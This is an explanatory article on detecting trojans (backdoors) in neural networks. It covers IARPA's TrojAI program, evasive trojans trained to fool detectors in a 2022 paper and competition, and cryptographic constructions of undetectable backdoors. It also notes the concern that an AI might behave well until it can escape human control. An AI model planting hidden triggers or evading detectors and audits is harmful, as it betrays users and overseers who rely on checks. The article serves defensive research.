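# Limits of trojan detection: IARPA's TrojAI program, evasive trojans and undetectable backdoors

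## What TrojAI tested and how well its detectors did

A trojan, usually called a backdoor in the cryptographic literature, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in an AI model. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. A model without a trojan is called a clean model.

*TrojAI*, a web page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a network that is trained to recognise stop signs and speed limit signs and then installed in a self-driving car. An attacker who can add pictures to the training set pastes a small red polygon onto some of the stop signs and labels those pictures "speed limit". The network learns to recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but to classify a stop sign with a red polygon as a speed limit sign. Engineers who test it on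 ordinary photographs see a good classifier, but the attacker can trigger the error by putting a red sticker on a real stop sign. A trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice the odd behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a military classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

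Attackers have opportunities to insert trojans because few organisations build a model from scratch. Kiran Karra, a research engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which worked on the problem, pointed out that developers often buy expensive models already trained, and that even those who train their own usually take some of the data from elsewhere.

### The program and its rounds

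TrojAI was a US government attempt to catch such models before anyone deploys them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the program in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The final report is Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The program's web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, gives the aim as detecting attacks "in a completed AI system". In other words, the defender receives a finished model and has to judge it without the training data. That restriction was deliberate, since a buyer seldom sees how the seller trained the model. (From 2022 the program also worked on removing trojans.)

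A TrojAI detector is a program that takes a whole model as input and returns a score for how likely the model is to be trojaned. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors, and an evaluation team led by NIST tested them. For each round, the evaluators built a new collection of models and published some of them, with labels showing which were trojaned, so that the teams could tune their detectors. They kept a test set on their own servers, where the submitted software ran without network access or human help, and held back a further set for checks. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours, and the results appeared on a public leaderboard that outsiders could also enter.

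Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in all, about half of them trojaned. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 labelled image classifiers and 100 test models. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models of up to 9 billion parameters. The evaluators reduced the number of labelled examples as the program went on, to push the teams towards more general detectors. The language-model round of April 2024 had 12 labelled models and 12 test models.

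TrojAI first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, and teams spent much of their time making their probabilities less extreme. The program then switched to AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing yields 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

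### Reading the weights, or searching for the trigger

Most of the successful detectors belonged to one of two families.

Weight analysis examines the model's parameters statistically, without running the model. A typical pipeline computes simple quantities for each layer (the mean, the spread, various norms, the largest singular values) and feeds them to an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled models. One variant fits a logistic regression to the weights themselves. It has to account for the arbitrary order of hidden units, because two networks can compute the same function with their weights in different orders. Sorting the weights within each layer helps, and it raised AUROC from 54% to 87% on a set of small digit classifiers trained from random initial weights.

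This method is fast. One team's pipeline processed all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes. But it needs labelled examples of trojaned models, and it outputs only a probability, with no evidence an analyst can check. Reese and colleagues found that it works less well on larger models. Their explanation is that many tiny changes can add up to a working trojan in a large model, while a small model needs larger changes, which are easier to detect.

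Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour. The detector takes some clean inputs and searches for a pattern that makes the model put them in a wrong class. It guides the search with gradients, which show how each small change to an input changes the output. If one small patch makes the model classify most pictures of class A as class B, the model is suspect. Older tools took about 50 hours on average to scan one object-detection model. ODSCAN, developed by a team from Purdue University, cut that to a few hundred seconds. It narrows the search to the most promising classes and image regions as it runs.

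Text needed a different method, because words are discrete and a gradient cannot move one word slightly towards another. The Purdue team's PICCOLO replaces each unknown word with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, then adjusts the probabilities. For language models, the same group built BAIT, which searches for the attacker's planted reply instead of the trigger. If a model has learned a fixed malicious sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the remaining words unusually likely. BAIT therefore tries each word fragment in the vocabulary as a beginning and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a continuation.

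Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, particularly as models got larger. The table gives the best AUROC they list for each family in selected rounds. A dash means the family's results don't include that round.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 91% | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 93% | – |
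| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 95% | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 92% | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 96% | 96% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 86% | 99% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 93% | 75% |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 100% | 100% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | – | 97% |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 99% | 99% |
| Botnet traffic, early 2024 | 71% | 72% |
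| Language models, April 2024 | 100% | – |

These scores are good, mostly above 90% across very different kinds of model, but uneven. The logistic-regression method reached 96% on one object-detection round but at most 56% on the next, in February 2023, which mixed several datasets and model designs.

### Which attackers the detectors faced

The evaluators planted nearly all of the trojans by poisoning training data, as in the traffic-sign example. Some image triggers were coloured polygons, and others were filters over the whole image, such as a sepia tone. Some worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour, and a single model could carry up to four triggers. In text, the trigger was a word or short phrase. Game-playing agents learned to walk into lava when they saw lava squares arranged in a cross. The evaluators left out trojans built into a model's architecture,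 reasoning that a buyer can find those by inspecting the network's structure.

The rounds had no adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows how the detectors work and designs the trojan to defeat them. The evaluators built the models and fixed them, and then the research teams tuned their detectors on labelled models made by the same process, submitting repeatedly. No attacker could examine a submitted detector and retrain the test models to evade it.

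The Android malware round of November 2023 came closest to being an exception. To make it difficult, the designers first tried some existing detection methods on their own trojaned models. The best of these, a gradient-based classifier, had an AUROC of 87% overall but only 62% against one of their ways of choosing the trigger. This was a mild form of adaptation, but both families of detector reached 99% once the teams had 120 labelled models from the round to work with. That suggests the labelled samples helped a lot, and a real attacker would not supply any.

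Some of the program's own researchers developed attacks outside the rounds. One method, GRASP, was based on the observation that gradient searches succeed because a trojaned model's output changes unusually slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. GRASP trains the trojan to make this effect weaker, and it evaded gradient-based inversion while the trojan kept working. Reese and colleagues say that the program's work on more advanced attacks was limited, and they list adaptive triggers and cryptographically secure trojans among the problems for future research.

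Detectors got their best scores on language models, but also their worst overall assessment. In the April 2024 round, several detectors ranked all 12 test models perfectly. This is unlikely to be luck, since if six of the 12 were trojaned, a random ranking would be perfect once in 924 tries. But 12 models are too few to show much about how often a detector misses trojans. A detector that catches only 60% of them would still catch six out of six about one time in twenty. BAIT was tested on more models, with an average AUROC of 98% over 125 language models, though its developers had fine-tuned 110 of those themselves, and the trojaned ones again had fixed target sentences.

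The trojans in that round were also easy to detect. The evaluators had trained the models to give a set response to a set phrase, and the models had memorised the phrases so thoroughly that they would reproduce them. Given the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would output the other two words. The evaluators later moved to subtler behaviour, such as answering a question correctly and then adding an advertisement for a fictional product.

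In the executive summary, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" and the traditional detection methods as obsolete for them and computationally infeasible. This is consistent with the perfect scores, which were for triggers that were fixed strings, in models that were small even by the standards of 2024. The summary is about triggers made of abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, for which there is no short phrase to recover. Keltin Grimes, a member of the evaluation team, and colleagues planted trojans of this kind, using a topic such as computer science as the trigger.

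### Whether the scores carry over

The evaluators tested whether good detectors had learned about trojans in general or only about a particular round. They took detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two. Transfer was weak. One team did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. The Purdue group's August detectors did well on their own round, transferred slightly to December and did badly on February. Its February detectors transferred better, with good results on August and middling ones on December, so experience with more rounds did help.

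The evaluators also checked whether teams had overfitted to the hidden test set, which a team could in principle do by submitting dozens of times. They compared detectors' scores on the public, test and holdout models of the February 2021 round. Detectors often did better on the public models, which is ordinary overfitting, but they did no better on the test set than on the holdout set. The leaderboard scores from that round therefore seem accurate, at least for models made in the same way.

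"In the same way" is a demanding condition, because detection accuracy varied with details that a buyer is unlikely to think of as security settings, such as the number of training epochs (passes through the data). An analysis of 70 good detectors from the August 2022 object-detection round found that they correctly classified 94% of models trained for fewer than four epochs and 75% of those trained for longer. They correctly classified 67% of models with a misclassification trigger, compared with 89% of the rest. These are correlations in a sparse sample, and some may reflect other differences between the models.

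Some detectors did work on new tests. One for game-playing agents was trained on one lava maze and, without any tuning, scored 98% on a new one with randomly placed lava. BAIT kept its perfect score when the evaluators revised the language-model round. Both detectors look for an effect of the trojan, either an agent with no aversion to lava or a sentence that the model completes by itself, which may be why they still worked. Moving from one type of AI to another was harder. Reese and colleagues report that techniques for images often failed on language until the teams substantially reworked them.

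The official rounds were also limited to trojans that worked well. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a trojaned model had to have an F1 score (a measure of answer accuracy, used there as the attack success rate) above 0.75 on triggered inputs. For the language models of April 2024, each trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. These thresholds kept the experiments clean, but an attacker may not need such reliability. A trojan that works one time in three is useful against a system with thousands of users, and planting it takes fewer poisoned examples.

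The evaluators also tested the detectors on weak trojans. For question answering, they kept the clean models from the test set and swapped in trojaned models that had failed the threshold, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered inputs. They then reran every detector that the teams had submitted up to March 2024. Median AUROC fell by less than 5 percentage points, which surprised the evaluators a little, so whatever the detectors had picked up was present in weak trojans too. NIST has released a large collection of leftover models from various rounds as *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), with a warning that some are poorly trained.

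In the language-model round, the evaluators found 12 models in which every trigger fell short of the 95% mark, and ran the best detector from each team on them. The top four had all scored 100% on the official test. On the weaker trojans their results varied widely, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small set, and the drop may not be typical. But it shows that a detector with a perfect score on strong trojans in a language model can do little better than guessing on weaker ones, which the question-answering result alone would not have suggested.

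### False alarms

A clean model can look trojaned. A network may learn a shortcut from its training data, for instance that a picture with grass in it probably shows a cow, and a patch of grass then affects it much as a planted trigger would. TrojAI's researchers named these accidental shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker could exploit them, and a trigger-inversion tool finds them readily because it searches for this kind of pattern.

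Natural and injected triggers can have similar success rates. In object detection, patches that exploit an ordinary model's weaknesses can succeed on more than 50% of images, while the triggers ODSCAN recovered from trojaned models often succeeded on only 50 to 70%. The Purdue group built a filter, Ex-Ray, to separate natural triggers from injected ones. It identifies which internal features distinguish one class from another in normal pictures, then checks whether the suspected trigger acts through those same features. If it does, the trigger is probably natural. Adding Ex-Ray to an existing scanner improved its accuracy by between 17% and 41%.

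Even so, false positives remained a problem, and the test conditions were easier than real-world conditions. The evaluators tried to make their models accurate and to harden them against adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker crafts to fool a model that has no trojan) so that detectors would not mistake ordinary errors for trojans. Models from public repositories are not prepared this way.

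The other difficulty is that when trojans are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false. Suppose an organisation scans 10,000 models, of which 10 are trojaned, with a detector that catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the detector outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is 95%, as good as most of the results in the table. It will catch 9 or 10 of the trojans, but it will also flag about 500 of the 9,990 clean models, so fewer than one flag in fifty will be correct. In a TrojAI-style collection, where half of the 10,000 models are trojaned, the same detector would raise 4,750 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct.

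For half of the flags to be right in the first case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. TrojAI's test sets were too small to confirm a rate that low. The largest had 504 models, about half of them clean, and a detector with no false alarms on 250 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of around 1%. A high AUROC would not show that a detector meets this target either, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a scanner for rare trojans has to work at the strictest ones.

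It is hard to say how rare trojans are in practice. The program tried its detection methods on models from public repositories, and Reese and colleagues report no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. The public cases they cite are mostly demonstrations by researchers, or models packaged with ordinary malicious code and no hidden trigger. They warn against taking this as a guarantee of safety, and the transfer results support that warning, because a detector tuned on one round's trojans could easily miss trojans made by someone else. But if the search found nothing because trojans really are scarce, then anyone who scans a public repository faces the same problem as the organisation with 10,000 models and 500 false alarms.

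## Trojans trained to evade detectors: the 2022 paper and competition

TrojAI's evaluators planted nearly all of their trojans without trying to hide them from detectors, so the detectors' high scores have two possible explanations. Trojans may be easy to find because a network cannot learn a hidden behaviour without changing detectably, or the scores may be high because hardly anyone had tried to conceal a trojan. Researchers had worked hard on faint triggers that a person looking through the training images would miss, but a faint trigger does not disguise the trained network.

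Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart in a 2022 paper, *How Hard is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (deep neural networks). They made evasive trojans, which are trained so that the whole network resembles a clean one, and ran existing detectors on them. The same year they held a competition in which some teams built trojans and others built detectors.

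### Making a trojaned network look clean

In the paper, the attacker controls all of a network's training and then hands over the finished network, like someone who uploads a model to a public library. The defender has clean data, knows the kinds of trigger in use, and can learn from a labelled set of the attacker's own trojaned networks. These conditions are unusually good for a defender, so a trojan that stays hidden under them should also get past an ordinary buyer.

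A reader's Chinese-language notes on the paper, *论文阅读笔记——How Hard Is Trojan Detection In Dnns*, describe three components. The main one, distribution matching, is meant to make trojaned networks as a group resemble clean ones in both their parameters and their outputs, rather than to evade a particular detector. If the two groups were identical, no detector could tell them apart. The match can never be complete, because a trojaned network has to respond to its trigger and a clean one does not, but an attacker who got close enough would not need to know which detector the buyer runs.

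Specificity matters because many trojans also respond to patterns that resemble the attacker's trigger, which makes them easier to detect. A defender who knows roughly what triggers look like can paste random patterns onto ordinary pictures and check how the network classifies them. If it puts most of them in one class, it probably has a trojan. Earlier researchers had usually called a trojan specific if it left accuracy on clean pictures intact. Mazeika and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the network to behave as a clean network would on a picture with the wrong trigger. This behavior can include wrong classifications, because random patches can make clean networks misclassify pictures too.

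Randomization corrects a side effect of distribution matching. The matched networks differed only slightly from clean ones, but they tended to differ in the same way, and a simple logistic regression on summary statistics of the parameters could detect the pattern. Randomization is meant to make the remaining differences vary from one network to the next.

The researchers trained more than 6,000 networks on four standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Some triggers were small patches and others were patterns blended into the whole image. Each trigger made a trojaned network assign any picture to one fixed class, the target class. The researchers then tested how well six detectors could tell trojaned networks from clean ones. One simple check measured a network's accuracy on clean pictures,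 and another measured its response to random triggers. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion tool, searches for a trigger for each class in turn. ABS stimulates a network's neurons and measures the effect on its output. MNTD learns a set of probing inputs and a small classifier that classifies a network from its outputs on them. The sixth detector was the logistic regression on parameter statistics.

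The evasive trojans had about the same attack success rates and clean accuracy as standard ones, and the detectors generally did worse on them. They were also harder to reverse-engineer, which was unexpected because they were not designed to be. Neural Cleanse identified the target class almost perfectly for standard trojans but did little better than chance for evasive ones. The results for locating the trigger were more mixed. MNTD and the parameter detector did worse on evasive trojans, while Neural Cleanse and ABS did about as well as on standard ones.

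Mazeika and colleagues submitted the paper to ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers thought the idea was not new enough and the tests were weak. Other researchers had already built evasive trojans for attackers who supply the whole model, and the paper did not compare its trojans with theirs. Its standard trojans came from two 2017 attacks that earlier work had repeatedly shown to be easy to detect. Those attacks only poison the training data, which gives the attacker less control than supplying the whole model. The reviewers also said the defences were not the best available.

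One of their objections is relevant to the later competition. In the paper's own results, the parameter detector was worse at detecting standard trojans than evasive ones, and the paper did not explain why. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) cites the paper without a conference or journal, so ICLR probably did not accept it.

### New detectors against evasive trojans

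The Trojan Detection Challenge was a NeurIPS 2022 competition that ran from July to November. It offered $50,000 in prizes, and 70 teams made 1,210 submissions. The competition's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), also describes a longer-term reason for the work, which is that a future AI system might behave well only until it had enough power to escape human control. The organisers considered planted trojans the closest thing to this that anyone could study at the time.

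Teams in the detection track received 1,000 labelled networks, half of them trojaned, from the same four image collections. They then had to score another 1,000. The organisers had made the trojans evasive, using specificity and similarity to clean networks. In two other tracks, every network was trojaned. Teams had to name the target class in one and mark the trigger's location and shape in the other. The measure for location was overlap, the area shared by the predicted and real patches divided by the total area they cover. Mazeika and colleagues compared the entries with Neural Cleanse, MNTD and, except for location, ABS.

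| Task | Best standard detector | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|
| Telling trojaned from clean (AUROC) | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Naming the target class (accuracy) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locating the trigger (overlap) | 6.6% | 28.4% |

The test set for the first task had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, and the winner put only about 50 of these pairs in the wrong order. The winning team was three employees of the trading company Exness, who had one working day a week for the competition. In an interview in Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), one of them, Pavel Pleskov, describes running all the experiments on a home-built computer on a balcony.

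The winning teams mainly analyzed weights using layer-by-layer statistics, as some TrojAI teams had done, and this worked well on the digit and photograph networks. They also used some trigger inversion, and most combined different methods for different kinds of network.

These results show that the low scores in the 2022 paper reflected the limits of the detectors available at the time, since outsiders developed better ones within a few months. They also found better ways to predict the target class, which Neural Cleanse could rarely identify once trojans were trained to evade detection. The trigger's location remained hard to recover, but that track had no standard trojans for comparison, so the low overlap may only show that the task is difficult.

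### The evasion track

In the evasion track, the teams were the attackers. Each team received 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target class, and had to submit 200 digit-recognition networks that met them with an average attack success rate of at least 97%. The organisers' server then ran MNTD, the accuracy check and the random-trigger check on the networks. A submission's score was the highest AUROC among the three detectors, and the lowest score won.

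The rules helped the defender in one respect. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the server trained MNTD on the submitted networks, always holding some back for testing, so an attacker could not win just by doing something MNTD had never seen. The attackers also had an advantage, because they knew which detectors they faced and could get feedback on trial submissions. The competition allowed five of these a day for about three months, according to its *Evasive Trojans Track* page (2022).

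Standard trojans scored 94.1%, and the organisers' evasive trojans scored 73.9%. The top three entries scored 54.2%, 52.6% and 49.3%, and Di Tang won with the lowest score.

The scoring had a flaw below an AUROC of 50%, where a lower score looks like a better disguise but can help the defender. An attacker can do no better than 50%, where the detector's ranking contains no information. At 30%, the detector gives the trojaned network the higher score in 30% of pairs and the clean network the higher score in the other 70%. A defender who noticed this could reverse the ranking and get an AUROC of 70%. A trojaned network might produce such a low score by looking too clean, for instance by ignoring random patches more reliably than clean networks do.

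Under the competition's scoring, an AUROC of 30% was better for the attacker than one of 50%. Because only the highest of the three AUROCs counted, teams could push the two simple checks well below 50% without hurting their score. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they had not foreseen this problem, and say that reversing the checks would have detected the submitted trojans better than chance. A score based on the distance from 50% would have removed the incentive. Even after the organisers allowed for the flaw, the top entries were more evasive than the baseline trojans. MNTD did no better than chance against them. As far as the organisers knew, no earlier attack had achieved this when MNTD could train on the attacker's own networks.

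### The final round

For the final round, the organisers used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, to make 1,000 new digit networks, half of them trojaned. The standard detectors failed on these, with AUROCs of 60.3% for Neural Cleanse, 49.8% for MNTD and 49.0% for ABS. But Di Tang, who had also come first at evading detectors, and a team called IUB both reached 100%, and Exness reached 99.7%.

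The IUB and Exness detectors both worked directly on the networks' parameters. This surprised Mazeika and colleagues, because a network has far more parameters than a picture has pixels, and a trojan's effect on them could be subtle. They concluded that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, and called this "good news for defenders".

The final round had no labelled examples. In the competition forum post *Final Round Dataset*, Mazeika (posting as mmazeika, 2022) explained that the organisers wanted to see how existing detectors coped with a change in the trojans. Under the rules, teams were expected to use their earlier detectors without modification. So detectors developed on the organisers' trojans also caught trojans that another team had made by a different method, and they transferred better than detectors did between TrojAI's early image rounds.

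The sample of 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks was also reasonably large. If a detector ranks every trojaned network above every clean one, some threshold separates the two groups without error, and the true false-alarm rate at that threshold is probably below about 0.6%. That limit is still well above the roughly 0.1% needed to scan a repository where one model in a thousand is trojaned. A defender without labelled examples would also have to guess the threshold.

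It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the competition. The detectors faced a new insertion method but otherwise mostly familiar conditions. Mazeika wrote in a forum post that the triggers and target classes followed the same distribution as before, and the detectors had already been trained on labelled digit networks. NIST warns that scores on TrojAI's leaderboards indicate performance only on the particular dataset, and the same caution applies to the competition's scores.

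The rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge also let teams use statistics of the whole test set, for example by looking for clusters. With 1,000 networks, half of them trojaned by one method, two clusters might be fairly easy to see, but a buyer with a single model can't use this approach.

The networks in the final round had only five layers and recognised only digits. This was partly deliberate, because the organisers restricted the evasion track to toy problems so that nobody would develop harmful trojans for advanced models. The detection track included larger image networks, and the winner's score there was nearly perfect. But all of these networks are far smaller than a modern language model, and Reese and colleagues found in TrojAI that weight analysis became less reliable as models grew.

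The most serious limitation is that the scoring gave attackers no reason to remove traces of their trojans from the weights, which is where IUB and Exness found them. The three detectors in the evasion track all judged a network by its outputs, and none examined its weights. The organisers' baseline for that track even left out randomization, which was meant to defeat detection based on parameter statistics. The final round shows that trojans that fool output-based detectors can still be obvious in the weights, but not that an attacker who tried to remove those traces would fail.

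The reviewers' objection about the parameter detector is some evidence that hiding trojans from it would be difficult. In the 2022 paper, Mazeika and colleagues tried to hide their trojans from parameter statistics, but that detector still found them more easily than standard ones. However, this was a first attempt by one group, and nobody in the competition followed it up.

NJUST never got to examine the new detectors that caught its trojans and try again. The evasion track closed on 24 October, and the final round, which opened on 2 November according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track* (2022) page, lasted only a few days. Each side won when it could adapt to an opponent whose methods were fixed. The attackers faced three known detectors, and the detector teams then faced one known type of trojan. A fairer test would have put the winning weight detectors on the evasion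 server, let the attackers work against them for another three months, and then let the detector teams respond.

In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) analysed a contest in which attacker and detector both keep adapting. They proved that the attacker eventually evades any detector of the type they studied, which judges a model by its outputs. The proof therefore does not cover the weight-based detectors that won the final round.

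Defenders who look for trojans in a model's weights may need the original weights for comparison, which TrojAI's defenders did not have. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a backdoor that an attacker can plant in an AI agent without retraining the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that advanced AI agents could spot the altered weights when asked to look, but that reliable detection required the original weights.

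## Backdoors proved undetectable under cryptographic assumptions

NJUST's trojans evaded the standard detectors, but new detectors caught them. Any attacker who tests a trojan only against existing detectors runs the same risk. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether cryptography could remove that risk by producing a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, including detectors not yet invented.

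"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. It performs well on applications the bank held back for testing. But Snoogle has built in a way to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy test can't reveal the scheme, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right combination of details.

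### What "undetectable" means

The 2022 paper describes the situation with three algorithms. Train, the honest procedure the bank asked for, takes labelled data and returns a classifier that answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). Snoogle instead runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier and a secret key. Activate takes any input and the key, and returns a nearby input on which the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer.

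The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell classifiers produced by Backdoor from those produced by Train. A test is any program that takes a classifier and outputs 0 or 1. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that works like the length of an encryption key. For every efficient test, the probability of outputting 1 may differ only negligibly between backdoored and clean classifiers, meaning that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

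In TrojAI's terms, this means every efficient detector has an AUROC of practically 50%. If a detector reached 60%, the bank could train a fresh clean model, score both it and Snoogle's model, and output 1 if Snoogle's scored higher. This test would output 1 for 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones, and that gap is far from negligible.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it meets the definition of undetectability for tests that can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it does so even for tests that receive the classifier's full description, including every weight.

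The definition always compares backdoored models with those produced by one particular training algorithm, Train. A backdoor that is undetectable when compared with one kind of clean model could be obvious when compared with another, and much of the later work depends on which models count as clean. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as n grows but gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

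### A hidden signature check

For the black-box result, Snoogle adds a small circuit that runs alongside the classifier and checks each input for a secret pattern. If the check fails, as it nearly always does, the classifier answers normally. If it passes, the circuit overrides the classifier with the answer Snoogle has encoded in the input.

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a checksum. Snoogle picks a random string of n bits, and an input passes only if n separate parities computed from it match the string. Any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the string has 128 bits, a bank that tried 2⁶⁰ random inputs (a billion a second for 36 years) would find one that passes with probability of about 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸, or one in 300 billion billion. Snoogle knows the string, so it can make any input pass by changing at most 128 coordinates, and it can set the answer by changing one more.

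Because the checksum's secret string is stored in the network, anyone who reads the weights can learn to use the backdoor, as can anyone who collects enough backdoored inputs. The full construction therefore replaces the checksum with a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. A signature scheme has a signing key, which produces signatures, and a verification key, which can only check them. The network contains the verification key, and Snoogle keeps the signing key. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle signs most of the loan application and writes the signature into the remaining details.

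This works for any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), which is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. The original and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so telling them apart by querying them would require forging one. Seeing other customers' signed applications doesn't make forgery easier, because each signature fits only its own message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

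Queries therefore can't certify that a classifier is robust. Even if Train produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, the backdoored version would have one near every input and still pass every efficient query test that the clean version passed.

None of this protects the backdoor from a detector that reads the weights, as TrojAI's do. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the verification circuit, and they say that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor. Training without tampering wouldn't normally produce a signature checker. The paper shows that one type of signature check fits into a network of only four layers, which would make it less conspicuous inside a deep network, but it does not prove that the check would go unnoticed.

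Even with access to the weights, no efficient program can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Trigger inversion depends on finding such inputs, so a better search wouldn't make it work. The buyer would have to rely on analyzing the weights or inspecting the network's structure.

### Tampering with the random numbers

The white-box result is about a simpler kind of classifier, which uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier is

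h(x) = sign( w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) )

Here x is the input, a list of d numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of d random numbers from the normal (Gaussian) distribution, and gᵢ·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights w, which determine how much each cosine counts towards the answer.

Snoogle runs this procedure faithfully on the bank's own data. The only thing it changes is the source of the random g's.

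The replacement comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues studied in 2021. Someone picks a secret direction s and publishes many pairs (y, z). Each y is a random Gaussian vector, and

z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1)

where γ is a large scaling factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to tell these pairs from pairs in which z is simply a random number between 0 and 1. It is easy for anyone who knows s, who can compute γ(y·s) and see that z is always close to its fractional part. Without s it appears to be very hard. The large γ magnifies any error in a guess at s, so even a fairly good guess gives fractional parts that look random.

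The evidence for this hardness comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a short step between two grid points is easy in two dimensions, but no known method is efficient in hundreds of dimensions, even on a quantum computer. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of this problem on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so the guarantee is conditional, but an algorithm that broke it would also threaten much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which relies on the same family of problems.

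For the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues use a variant that keeps only the vectors whose z is close to ½. These vectors look like ordinary Gaussian noise to anyone without the secret vector, but multiplying any of them by it gives a whole number plus a half, to within a tiny error. The vectors therefore lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the secret direction, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Snoogle uses pancake vectors as the g's and keeps the secret vector as its key.

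To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the input. Take a feature for which g·x + b is 0.1. Its value is cos(2π × 0.1), the cosine of 36 degrees, which is 0.81. Suppose that adding the key raises g·x by 3.5. The three whole turns make no difference to a cosine, and the half turn reverses its sign, so the feature becomes −0.81. The same thing happens to every other feature. The weighted sum therefore goes from, say, 2.3 to about −2.3, and a refusal becomes an approval. (The flip is very slightly inexact, so the proof assumes that the sum isn't too close to zero to begin with.)

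A detector for this backdoor could also be used to identify pancake vectors. Given a batch of vectors of unknown origin, one could use them as the g's, train the rest of the classifier normally and run the detector on the result. If the detector did noticeably better than guessing, it would reveal where the vectors came from, a problem assumed to be too hard to solve efficiently. This argument applies to weight analysis, trigger inversion and any other efficient method, even if the bank has all the training data. An audit confirming that Snoogle ran the right program on the right data would also miss the backdoor unless it checked the random numbers.

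The construction has weaknesses as an attack. Activate adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a more damaging problem, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples for these classifiers that are stronger than the ones the key provides. The theorem is still correct and the backdoor is still undetectable, but the key gives Snoogle no power that a skilled outsider lacks. The bank would be unwise to use even an honest classifier of this kind for loan decisions.

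Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one layer of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The network's random weights vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is a problem known as sparse PCA (principal component analysis), and the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve it. This backdoor can only change refusals into approvals.

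### How far the 2022 theorems reach

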